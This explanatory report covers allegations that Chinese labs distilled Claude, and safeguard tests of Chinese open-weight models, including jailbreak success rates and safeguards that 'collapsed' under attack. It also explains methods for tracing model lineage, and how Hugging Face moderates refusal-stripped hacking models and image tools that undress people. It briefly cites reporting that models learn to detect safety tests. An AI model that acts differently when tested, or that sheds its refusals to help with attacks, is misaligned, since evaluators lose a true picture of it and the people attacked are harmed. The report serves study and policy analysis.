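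Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) takes a similar view in a joint report published in November. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side has published measurements that separate these factors.

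Kimi K3 provides some indirect evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved 20 times on average.

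The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on cyberattack tests despite its strong general scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. The testers had switched off such filters on the American models, which revealed abilities that ordinary customers rarely see.

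This fits the results, but Moonshot may simply have put less effort into training for cyberattacks. Kimi K3 also did better than GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had been the most capable open-weight model on these tests in June. A developer also can't assume that filtering its model's answers will keep dangerous skills from spreading. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless-looking outputs can still increase the open model's harmful capabilities.

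### Do the resulting models lack safeguards?

Anthropic says that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards" and then, more cautiously, that they are "unlikely to retain" Claude's protections. It reports no safety test of any model from the three companies.

"Retain" is slightly misleading here, because a student model doesn't start with Claude's refusals. It would have to learn them from the training data, and requests about coding and tool use rarely lead to a refusal. Training on Claude's answers also doesn't copy Claude's filters.

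Claude's safeguards therefore probably don't carry over to the distilled model. Coding examples written by people wouldn't teach a model to refuse dangerous requests either, so the developer has to add its own safety post-training in both cases. The quality of that training may matter much more than whether the model was trained on Claude's outputs.

Distillation could still weaken refusals that a student model already has, as it did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. This would be a concern if a company trained its model on Claude's answers after its own safety post-training, but Anthropic doesn't say at what stage of training the companies used the answers.

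If distillation were the main cause of weak safeguards, models trained on Claude's answers should be less safe than similar models that weren't. If the developer's own post-training matters most, safety should vary between developers and between releases, regardless of which model's answers they trained on. The available test results fit the second explanation somewhat better, though none of the tests was designed to compare the two.

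DeepSeek's models have done poorly in tests of their safeguards. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American reference models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro only occasionally refused cyberattack tasks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that V4-Pro's safeguards "collapsed almost completely" under deliberate attack.

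Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted offensive cyber operations in the joint British and American test despite its safeguards. But an earlier version, Kimi K2.6, withstood an old, well-known attack on its refusals that worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to work by the lab Neo Research reported in The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

There are few independent tests of MiniMax, even though Anthropic says MiniMax collected by far the most exchanges. In November 2025, the company Holistic AI found MiniMax M2 more resistant than OpenAI's GPT to attacks meant to bypass refusals. TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Are Rising Fast. Should You Trust Them?* reports that some of the same kinds of attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

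The company with the most exchanges had one of the better results, and the company with the fewest had some of the worst, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more distillation weakens safeguards. However, the tests used different attacks and covered different models, and MiniMax may have released M2 before it collected most of the exchanges.

The tests of GLM-5.2 are also relevant because Anthropic did not accuse its developer, Z.ai, in February. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones.

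The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyberattack part. This seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests. The wording of the tasks may explain the difference, since CAISI's 30 requests stated a harmful purpose and its ten software tasks did not.

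GLM-5.2 may not show that weak safeguards can arise without distillation, even though Anthropic hadn't accused its developer, Z.ai. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

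Part of the gap between Claude and the open-weight models comes from the test setup. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers instead of through Z.ai's hosted service. This fairly reflects what a user would encounter in each case, but it doesn't show how well the models would refuse without filters, which is the comparison that matters for inheritance.

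Political censorship is another reason to look at the developers' own choices. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Chinese government talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, told TechCrunch that China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in cyberattacks or biology. Moonshot can evidently restrict what its models say, so weak safeguards elsewhere may reflect its priorities more than the teacher model.

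Anthropic's third claim is therefore partly right about how these models behave, since several of them help with cyberattack tasks that American companies' products would block. But the tests don't support the idea that distillation from Claude causes this.

### China's reply and the objection about American training data

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear to have published a detailed answer to Anthropic's evidence, though Chinese officials have said more about distillation. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials complained about the collection of American models' outputs and warned that some of it could be intellectual property theft. According to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitments.

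Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September China had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

A common objection is that American AI companies also trained their models on other people's work. Johnson notes that media organizations, artists and other creators are suing several of these companies for using their work without permission or payment. A company that defends training on other people's work will find it awkward to argue that nobody may train on its own model's output.

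The objection is about fairness, and it doesn't bear on whether the three companies collected Claude's outputs or whether their models are safe. The creators' lawsuits are largely about copyright, while Anthropic complains of fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. Distillation itself is not illegal, according to the Reuters review. Someone could consistently accept training on published text and still object to opening accounts under false identities.

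### Two bills in Congress

The main bill against this kind of distillation is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It covers closed-source American models, so it would apply to Claude but not to American open-weight models. According to *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a summary by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, the Secretary of State would have to identify foreign entities that are extracting American models' capabilities and put them on a public list of attackers. The government could then impose financial sanctions on them or add them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them.

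The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill a week after its introduction on April 15, 2026. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) gives the vote as 43 to 0. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. The bill has apparently not become law, since Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging its passage on November 15.

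Critics say the bill defines extraction too broadly. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes concerns that the definition relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics want to limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research.

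They also object that the government could put a company on the list largely on the word of an AI developer, and they want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. Anthropic's post, for example, names three companies and describes the evidence against them, but it includes no specific metadata that a company could examine and dispute.

The government could use the Entity List without a new law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it had not done so over distillation as of mid-October. Anthropic reported further large-scale distillation attempts that month and added technical restrictions to make Claude's reasoning harder to extract.

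The other bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is milder. It would direct NIST to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks by organizations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides are sponsoring it. As Johnson points out, NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-weight development depends on. The bill was new when CyberScoop reported on it on October 22, and there are no reports of a vote since.

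Both bills target the collection of outputs. If they worked, Chinese developers might make slower progress or pay more for training data. But if safeguards depend mainly on a developer's own post-training, making distillation harder would do little to make the developer's next model refuse dangerous requests.

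## Tests that reconstruct a model's ancestry

Anthropic used its own server logs to trace the accounts it complained about. Someone who downloads a model from a public hub has no such logs, so they can either trust the publisher's description of where the model came from or test the model itself.

### What publishers declare

Hugging Face relies on publishers to name a model's parent, but it doesn't require them to or check the names they give. If a publisher names a parent without saying how the model derives from it, the site infers the relation, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*.

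According to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, publishers don't have to write a description. Staff members fill some of the gaps by hand, one page at a time, on a site with millions of pages. In *Add base_model metadata*, davanstrien proposed adding a missing parent entry for one model, and a maintainer accepted the change. In *Add metadata and improve model card*, nielsr proposed adding a missing parent entry and a missing license for another model.

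It is hard to measure how complete the parent field is, because a blank looks the same on an original model and on a derivative whose publisher left it empty. Only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare any training data, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of how licenses change along AI supply chains. The study also notes that a November 2025 audit of Hugging Face documentation by Stalnaker and colleagues mapped the supply chain from declared metadata alone and therefore covers only part of it. Even among the openly labeled models that 10a Labs counted, 6.3% had no identifiable base model.

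### What a digital signature can prove

A cryptographic signature makes a model's files harder to tamper with unnoticed. The publisher runs the files through a hash function, which produces a short string that changes if even one parameter changes, and signs that string with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files.

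A cryptographic signature on a model's files protects users against someone who swaps the files or uploads a doctored model under a well-known developer's name. It does little to track derivatives, because fine-tuning and compression both change the files. The original signature then no longer matches, and the new publisher can sign the result with a different key or leave it unsigned.

Publishers could also sign a statement that identifies the parent model by its hash. Statements for successive models would form a chain of claims, and signers could not easily disown false ones. But a signed statement can still be false, and the signing key may belong to a pseudonymous account. For some compressed copies, others could check the claim by repeating the conversion and comparing the files. Repeating fine-tuning is much harder because it requires the same data and settings, and often the same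 hardware.

A signature also has no bearing on safety. The creator of Dolphin could sign a safety-removed model, and the signature would be perfectly valid.

### Comparing a suspect's answers with a possible parent's

If the publisher hasn't credibly declared a model's lineage, an investigator has to infer it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only a model's outputs, so it also works on a model that can be reached only through a company's website. The test works because fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derivative still tends to pick the same words as its parent.

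The tester first draws a large number of short random prompts. Prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", are useless because nearly every model would continue them the same way. The suspect and the candidate parent each get every prompt, and the tester looks only at the first token of each reply. Their agreement is

μ = (prompts on which both models give the same token) / (all prompts)

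No value of μ proves a relationship, because two unrelated models that both learned English will often agree. The tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models, which should resemble the candidate but can't be the suspect's ancestors. For each control, a z-test gives the probability that the suspect would agree this much more with the candidate by chance if it were no closer to the candidate than to that control. The suspect must agree significantly more with the candidate than with every control. Each extra comparison raises the risk of a false positive, so a standard correction tightens the thresholds to keep the overall risk at 5%.

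Suppose a suspect model agrees with a candidate on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 540. The gap of 0.08 is about 3.6 times its standard error, and chance would produce one that large about 15 times in 100,000, so the test would indicate a relationship. If the closest control had agreed on 600 prompts, chance would produce the gap about 18% of the time, and the test would not indicate a relationship.

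Nikolić and colleagues ran this test on more than 600 popular Hugging Face models without specifying a suspected parent for any of them. Precision is the share of reported relationships that are correct, and recall is the share of real derivatives that the test detects.

| Prompts | Precision, models with 1 to 4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, models under 1 billion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
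| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95% and recall 80% to 90%. Precision drops as prompts are added, because with enough prompts the test also detects slight similarities between unrelated models. Recall can't reach 100% because the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases in the first group and 89% in the second.

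The choice of controls matters even more. When the researchers cut the controls to four random models, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The smaller ones included specialized models for subjects such as medicine and programming, and a programming model resembles any other programming model more than it resembles four general ones. When the tester already suspected a particular parent, precision was close to 100%.

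*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) reports a false positive for this test. EleutherAI trained two Pythia models of the same size separately, one on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy. The two models agreed on 79.8% of prompts. A fine-tuned derivative of the first model agreed with it on only 77.1%, and no control model exceeded 64.5%. The test would have declared the two separately trained models related, with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 that the result was chance.

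The example is somewhat unfair, since Kuditipudi and colleagues took their prompts from the Pile, which both models were trained on, instead of choosing random ones. Still, any test that infers ancestry from similar answers has this problem. Developers increasingly train on the same public text and on outputs from the same few large models, so their models may resemble each other without sharing any parameters.

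### Traces of the order of training

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a test that avoids this problem. A language model memorizes passages from late in its training slightly better than earlier ones, and its fine-tuned derivatives keep some of this pattern. The researchers compare it to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of older writing remain under the new text.

The tester needs a record of the order in which the parent saw its training data. From that record, the tester samples many passages and measures how probable the suspect finds each one. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so the tester divides by the probability that an unrelated reference model gives the same passage. The statistic is

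φ = ρ( log [p_suspect(xᵢ) / p_reference(xᵢ)], tᵢ )

where xᵢ is a passage, tᵢ is the point at which the parent saw it, and ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and around 0 when they have nothing to do with each other.

Developers usually shuffle their training data at random. An unrelated model can't reflect that order, even if it trained on the same text, so any correlation with the order should be due to chance. Investigators can therefore calculate an exact p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would show a correlation at least that strong. The Pythia model for which the other test gave a misleading result had a p-value of about 10⁻²³ against its own training order and 0.15 against the order of its near-twin.

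The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 is weak evidence over 10,000 passages, with a p-value of about 0.16, but over a million passages its p-value is about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 public derivatives of Pythia models and 12 of OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Unusually, the developers of both families published the training data in the order the models saw it. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for 25 of the Pythia derivatives. It was below 10⁻⁴ for all 12 OLMo derivatives and below 10⁻¹³ for nine of them. The test failed on two small Pythia derivatives and gave weak evidence for a third. All three were much worse than their parents at predicting ordinary text, so their makers had apparently changed them a great deal. As a check, the researchers also tested six models that had not been trained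 on either Pythia data order, and none of the p-values was below 0.1.

The test also revealed an error in a model's declared lineage. EleutherAI's documentation lists pythia-2.8b-deduped, which many researchers use to study how models learn, as trained on the version of the Pile without duplicates. The test gave a p-value of 0.91 for that version's training order and about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the full Pile's. Somebody had almost certainly mixed up the files. A signature would not have caught this, because the publisher would have signed the wrong model in good faith.

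The main obstacle is that the test needs a record of the order of the training data, which most developers keep private. A developer can run the test itself, but outsiders then have to trust a company that may be accusing a competitor. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer could disclose part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles, so that others could verify the finding.

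Cost is less of a problem, since the researchers estimated that testing a model through a commercial service would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. If a service returns only text, without probabilities, the tester can estimate them from sampled replies. Even one reply per passage gave a p-value of about 0.0002 for an OLMo model.

They also tried to identify a model from text that someone else had already published, without querying the model. The method that needed less compute required several hundred thousand tokens of text, so it couldn't show which model wrote a single social media post. The other worked on a few hundred tokens, but the parent's developer first had to repeat the model's final stage of training several times on reshuffled data.

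### Checking a claimed parent

Agreement between two models is symmetric, so it can't show which one is the parent. Knowing the parent matters in a license dispute, because the developer of the original has rights that the maker of the derivative lacks. It also matters for safety, because flaws pass only from parent to child.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, designed a test for a trusted examiner who has both models' parameters and wants to know whether one is the direct parent of the other. The examiner first calculates a third model from the difference between them:

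θ_third = θ_start + θ_parent − θ_child

Here θ_start is the set of parameters the parent's training started from. The third model is meant to contain whatever the child lost or changed during fine-tuning. If the claim is true, the knowledge in the child and the third model should add up to the knowledge in the parent.

To check this, the examiner gives all three models the same questions and converts their answers into lists of numbers. A small neural network, trained on known parents and children, combines the lists for the child and the third model. The score is the similarity between the combined list and the parent's list.

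The test recognized 97% of true relationships in a family of Llama 3.1 8B derivatives, with 2% false alarms, and 99% in a Qwen2.5 1.5B family, with 1% false alarms. On 20 further models from the Phi-4, Qwen-3, Mistral and Gemma families, it recognized 98% to 99%, with 1% to 3% false alarms. But the samples were small. The Llama family had five parents and 22 further derivatives, and the Qwen family had two parents and 49 derivatives.

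The score also falls with each generation, which helps an examiner reject a false claim from the maker of a grandparent or some other relative. Among image classifiers, typical scores were 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents, 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents and at most 0.20 for unrelated models. The evidence for language models is weaker, because Shang and colleagues did not have enough grandparent models and used siblings instead.

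The theorem offered in support of the method, as stated, shows only that a true child meets the condition. The argument that an unrelated model can't also meet it depends on an assumption about how fine-tuning changes parameters, so the measured error rates are better evidence than the theorem.

### Using a third relative to find the parent

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler way to tell parent from child when the parameters are available. The method adds a third model from the same family, the witness, and measures the angle, from one model, between the directions to the other model and to the witness.

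In a simplified example, each model has two parameters. The parent is at (0, 0), one child is at (1, 0), and another child, the witness, is at (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From the first child, the direction to the parent is (−1, 0) and the direction to the witness is (−1, 1), so their cosine is about 0.71. This cosine is higher because both directions include reversing the first child's fine-tuning. The model with the lower cosine is therefore the parent.

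Real models have billions of parameters, and two separate fine-tuning runs rarely change them in the same direction. Across the language models in the study, the average cosine was 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child.

The researchers collected 176 language models in 16 families, each with one base model at its root. With a single witness, the rule picked the right parent in 95.3% of 1,542 decisions. Two older methods that use no witness were right 77% and 74% of the time. Averaging over every available witness raised accuracy to 99.4%. A variant that compares only the main directions of change reached 100% and also found the root of each of the 16 families. The evaluation took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

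The failures follow from the geometry. If ρ is the cosine between the two children's changes and λ is the size of the first child's change divided by the size of the witness's, the rule works when

ρ < λ/2

The rule can therefore fail if both children changed in nearly the same way or if the first child barely changed at all. Three Qwen derivatives from different accounts had changed in practically identical ways, perhaps because their makers had followed the same recipe, and the rule failed whenever one of them served as the witness for another. Nearly half of the 73 errors came from one family of very small models, SmolLM2-135M, where one derivative had changed tens of thousands of times less than some of its siblings.

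Telling a parent-child pair from a pair of siblings is harder. The method got this right about 82% of the time after the researchers calibrated it on other families. It also assumes we already know which models belong to the family, though adding one unrelated model to a family didn't cause errors when the method used all the witnesses.

The method worked well on compressed models. When Li and colleagues reduced the precision of every model in three families to eight bits, one witness was still enough for 97% of decisions. They also built five short chains, each by fine-tuning a model three times in succession, and the method ordered the generations correctly in all five. That is encouraging for tracing longer chains, but a chain on a public hub may include models that nobody can find.

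### Rebuilding a whole family tree

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, published in November 2026, attempts to reconstruct the whole tree at once without looking at parameters. It needs the probabilities each model gives to example answers for various tasks. Training on a task makes answers to that task more probable, and later generations inherit the increase. A direct child should improve on one task relative to its parent and stay about the same on the rest.

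The method calculates the change in average log-probability for every task and scores each possible parent:

score = largest increase − max(second-largest increase, size of the largest decrease)

Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. In the invented figures below, each change is the translation model's value minus the candidate parent's.

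| Candidate parent of the translation model | Mathematics | Translation | Summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | +0.9 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| The mathematics model (the true parent) | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A summary model made from the base | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| A summary model made from the translation model | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The true parent gets the highest score because only one step separates it from the translation model. An algorithm then finds the tree whose links have the highest total score.

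The researchers built 25 trees of seven or nine models from Llama and Qwen bases. The method found the right parent for 74% of the models with the actual fine-tuning examples, and for 56% with similar examples that the models weren't trained on. Treating every model as a direct child of the base would have been right for 32%. Another method, based on agreement between outputs, scored 62% and 51% in the same two tests, but the researchers had to specify the base model before it could determine which of two linked models was the parent.

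An outsider will rarely have the fine-tuning examples, so 56% is the more realistic figure. Results also varied a lot between trees. For those built from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy without the original examples was only 23%, worse than assuming every model descends directly from the base.

These conditions were also favorable, because the researchers knew every fine-tuning task, supplied the base model and left no model out of the tree. On a public hub, a missing model could easily be the link that matters, such as an upload its owner has since deleted. Open-weight models also have less need for this approach, because comparing parameters directly recovered every link in every tree, though not its direction. A method like Witness Overlap could then supply the direction.

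### How often an alarm is right

A test with a low false-alarm rate can still wrongly flag many models if few of those tested are descendants. Suppose a hub checks 1,000 models for descent from one particular parent, and 50 of them are descendants. The test catches 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it will flag 0.85 × 50 = 42.5 descendants and 0.01 × 950 = 9.5 non-descendants. About 82% of the flagged models are descendants, and the test misses seven or eight descendants.

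This gets worse as descendants become rarer. The last column of the table uses a much lower false-alarm rate, which Li and colleagues measured by running the output-agreement test on their own collection. They compared 160 descendants with their true roots and with 2,400 wrong ones. The test found 91% of the true relationships and gave one false alarm.

| Descendants among 1,000 models | Alarms that are right, with 1% false alarms | Alarms that are right, with 1 false alarm in 2,400 |
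|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% | 99% |
| 5 | 30% | 91% |
| 1 | 8% | 67% |

One false alarm is too few to establish the false-alarm rate. The true rate could easily be three times the observed one, which would lower the 67% to about 40%. The precision Nikolić and colleagues report also depends on their collection, in which most models were derived from one of the candidate parents. In a search for the descendants of one obscure model among the millions on Hugging Face, the test's positive results would be wrong far more often.

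Very small p-values largely solve this problem. If a hub with 2.9 million models used the training-order test and flagged only results below 10⁻⁸, it could expect about 0.03 false alarms. But the hub would need the parent's training order and would have to run millions of compute-intensive tests. It would be more practical to run a test that takes little compute first, then a stricter one on whatever it flags. An investigator who already has reason to suspect a model is in a better position than a hub that screens everything, because a true relationship is more likely to begin with.

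### Merges, distilled students and hidden parents

A merge has several parents, but most of these methods are designed to find only one, and the tree method doesn't cover merges. Li and colleagues merged pairs of siblings and found that a single witness correctly placed the result below their common root in about 96% to 97% of cases. However, the method can't identify the two models that were merged, which may be the important part for safety. A test that identified all of Ma and colleagues' Qwen merges as descendants of Qwen would be correct, but it wouldn't show how much of each merge came from the safety-removed parent.

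Distillation may leave no link between the parameters of teacher and student, so a comparison of parameters can miss the teacher. *Witness Overlap*, for example, treats DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the root of a family, even though DeepSeek made that model by training a Qwen model on answers from R1. The method correctly identified the other models in the family as descendants of the distilled model, but the collection included neither its parent, the Qwen model, nor its teacher, R1.

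Shang and colleagues tested whether their method could still recognize a descendant after distillation into a model with a different structure. They used image classifiers and had to distill each student back into the original structure before testing it. The method recognized 76% of the students when distillation had worked fairly well and 36% when it had worked poorly. They call the 76% result "almost perfect detection", which overstates it.

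None of these studies reports a comparable figure for language models with a known teacher, so the tests can't yet show whether Moonshot's or MiniMax's models learned from Claude. Similar answers alone would be weak evidence, because the two separately trained Pythia models also agreed closely.

A publisher may also try to hide a model's ancestry. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the publisher isn't trying to defeat the test, and Li and colleagues exclude deliberate tampering from their claims. Shang and colleagues tested some forms of tampering, and their method missed more relationships, especially among language models, though the strongest changes also made the models less useful. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence that two models are unrelated when the publisher has a reason to hide the connection.

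The published accuracy figures provide little evidence of how well the tests work on models from such publishers. Researchers need models with known parents to check a test's answers, and for public models they mostly relied on the lineage declared on Hugging Face. Most of the evidence that the tests work therefore comes from models whose makers disclosed the parent model. A mistaken declaration, like the one for the Pythia model, could also make a correct answer count as an error.

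### Ancestry and safety

Even a perfect ancestry test would not show whether a model is safe. Meta's Llama 3.1, a legal assistant made from it and a version with its refusals removed all belong to the same family. In the invented chain at the start of this report, the app maker might have learned from a test that the neutral-looking copy descended from a reputable company's model, and been falsely reassured.

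Knowing a model's parent can still help with safety testing beyond showing whether the model lost its refusals or never had any. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites a method for finding backdoors that works less well without the base model's parameters. And when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used model, users of its descendants can use a list of them to decide which models to test first.

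## How Hugging Face moderates altered models

Whether Hugging Face should host a model depends on its content policy and on how the company applies that policy to more than 3 million models. Knowing the model's ancestry isn't enough to decide. The policy's clauses on hacking don't mention refusals, so the company has to judge case by case whether a model with its safeguards removed breaks them.

### What the policy prohibits

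Hugging Face's content policy is dated April 10, 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to it by October 21, 2026 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*).

The two Hugging Face clauses most relevant to hacking prohibit content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*.

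The words "designed to" make the rule depend on the maker's purpose. A model that never refuses will answer requests for attack code, but that doesn't show that its maker designed it for attacks. The maker may have wanted a model that writes violent fiction or discusses drug doses.

The clause about malicious code is harder to interpret. It could cover every model that can write malware on request, which would include most capable coding models, even unmodified ones. Or it could cover only files that contain malware, in which case it has little to do with refusals. Such files are the easy cases, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the hub disabled five such models in November, some of them advertised as "uncensored". According to *Hugging Face*, a page by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, a partner company scans models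 on the site for malicious code. That kind of scan checks the contents of the files rather than what the model will write.

The policy is stricter about child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. Before uploading, users must take steps to minimize the risk that someone could use their content to generate such material. The duty applies whatever the uploader's purpose, and removing a model's refusals arguably raises that risk. But ConductAtlas lists the duty as one for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

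Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances. ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets no criteria or procedure. The company could take down any model whose safeguards have been removed without changing its policy, but the clause doesn't require it to. Hugging Face can also suspend or close accounts, and users can appeal.

### One removal in October 2026

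In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a derivative of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found similar models still on the site in November.

| Model | How the uploader presented it | Status in November |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 derivative | Refusals removed, for offensive hacking | Removed in early October |
| Another GLM-5.3 derivative from the same account | Refusals removed; said to refuse 7.5% of harmful requests | Online, for users who accept conditions |
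| Kimi K3.1 derivative from the same account | "Unrestricted" | Online |
| GLM-5.3 derivative from a different account | Built for offensive cybersecurity | Online |
| DeepSeek 4.1 derivatives | For offensive hacking | Online |

The policy's wording explains part of this pattern. The page for the removed model stated a prohibited purpose, while the same account's other models only advertised a lack of restrictions. But it can't explain why the GLM-5.3 derivative from the other account stayed up. That model's creators claim to have tested it by having it generate working keyloggers and ransomware, a use that seems to fall under both hacking clauses.

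Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Perhaps its moderators mostly act on complaints and nobody had complained about the other models. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, any user can report a repository, and the report opens a public discussion. It isn't known whether a report led to the October removal.

A rule that depends on how uploaders describe their models is also easy to get around. An uploader can delete the words "offensive hacking" and publish the same files again. Nobody has compared the removed model with the one its uploader kept online, so it is unclear how much they differ apart from the description. If candid descriptions lead to removal, the rule will encourage laundering, because more uploaders will write neutral descriptions and unsafe derivatives will become harder to find.

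Judging models by their behavior would avoid this problem. But in SaferAI's test, the unmodified GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack tasks, so a hub that removed every model with such a result would have to remove major developers' own releases as well as hobbyists' derivatives.

GitHub has a more detailed test for AI tools that make sexual or extremist media. It considers how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation and links contain, and what support its maintainers give. Under a similar test for hacking, an uploader could not comply just by deleting two words from a title if the page still described successful malware tests. But moderators would have to read far more of each page, and the uploader could delete the description of the tests too.

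### Image tools that undress people

Image tools can cause harm on Hugging Face's own servers. Besides downloadable files, the site hosts Spaces, which are free demonstrations that people use in a browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined whether people can use Spaces to undress someone in a photograph.

On June 25, 2026, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. An AI model then read the source code of the Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% showed evidence of a check on their output, and none checked the user's request or the uploaded picture. Their report doesn't say how many Spaces the 3% is based on.

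Source code can't show whether a model would refuse a request, so the researchers also tested the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress that person, and seven complied. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, writes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request. The person in the picture wasn't real, but the code review found no sign that the tools could distinguish such a picture from a photo of a real person.

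To find out what people ask for, the researchers spent a week running their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded every request and returned an error message instead of an image. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% asked to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture, and 6.7%, or about 50, targeted a minor. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a subset.

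Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't presented their Spaces as sexual. It could also be too high, since a user who gets an error may reword the request and try again, and each version would count as a distinct request. Either way, the experiment shows substantial demand for something the site prohibits.

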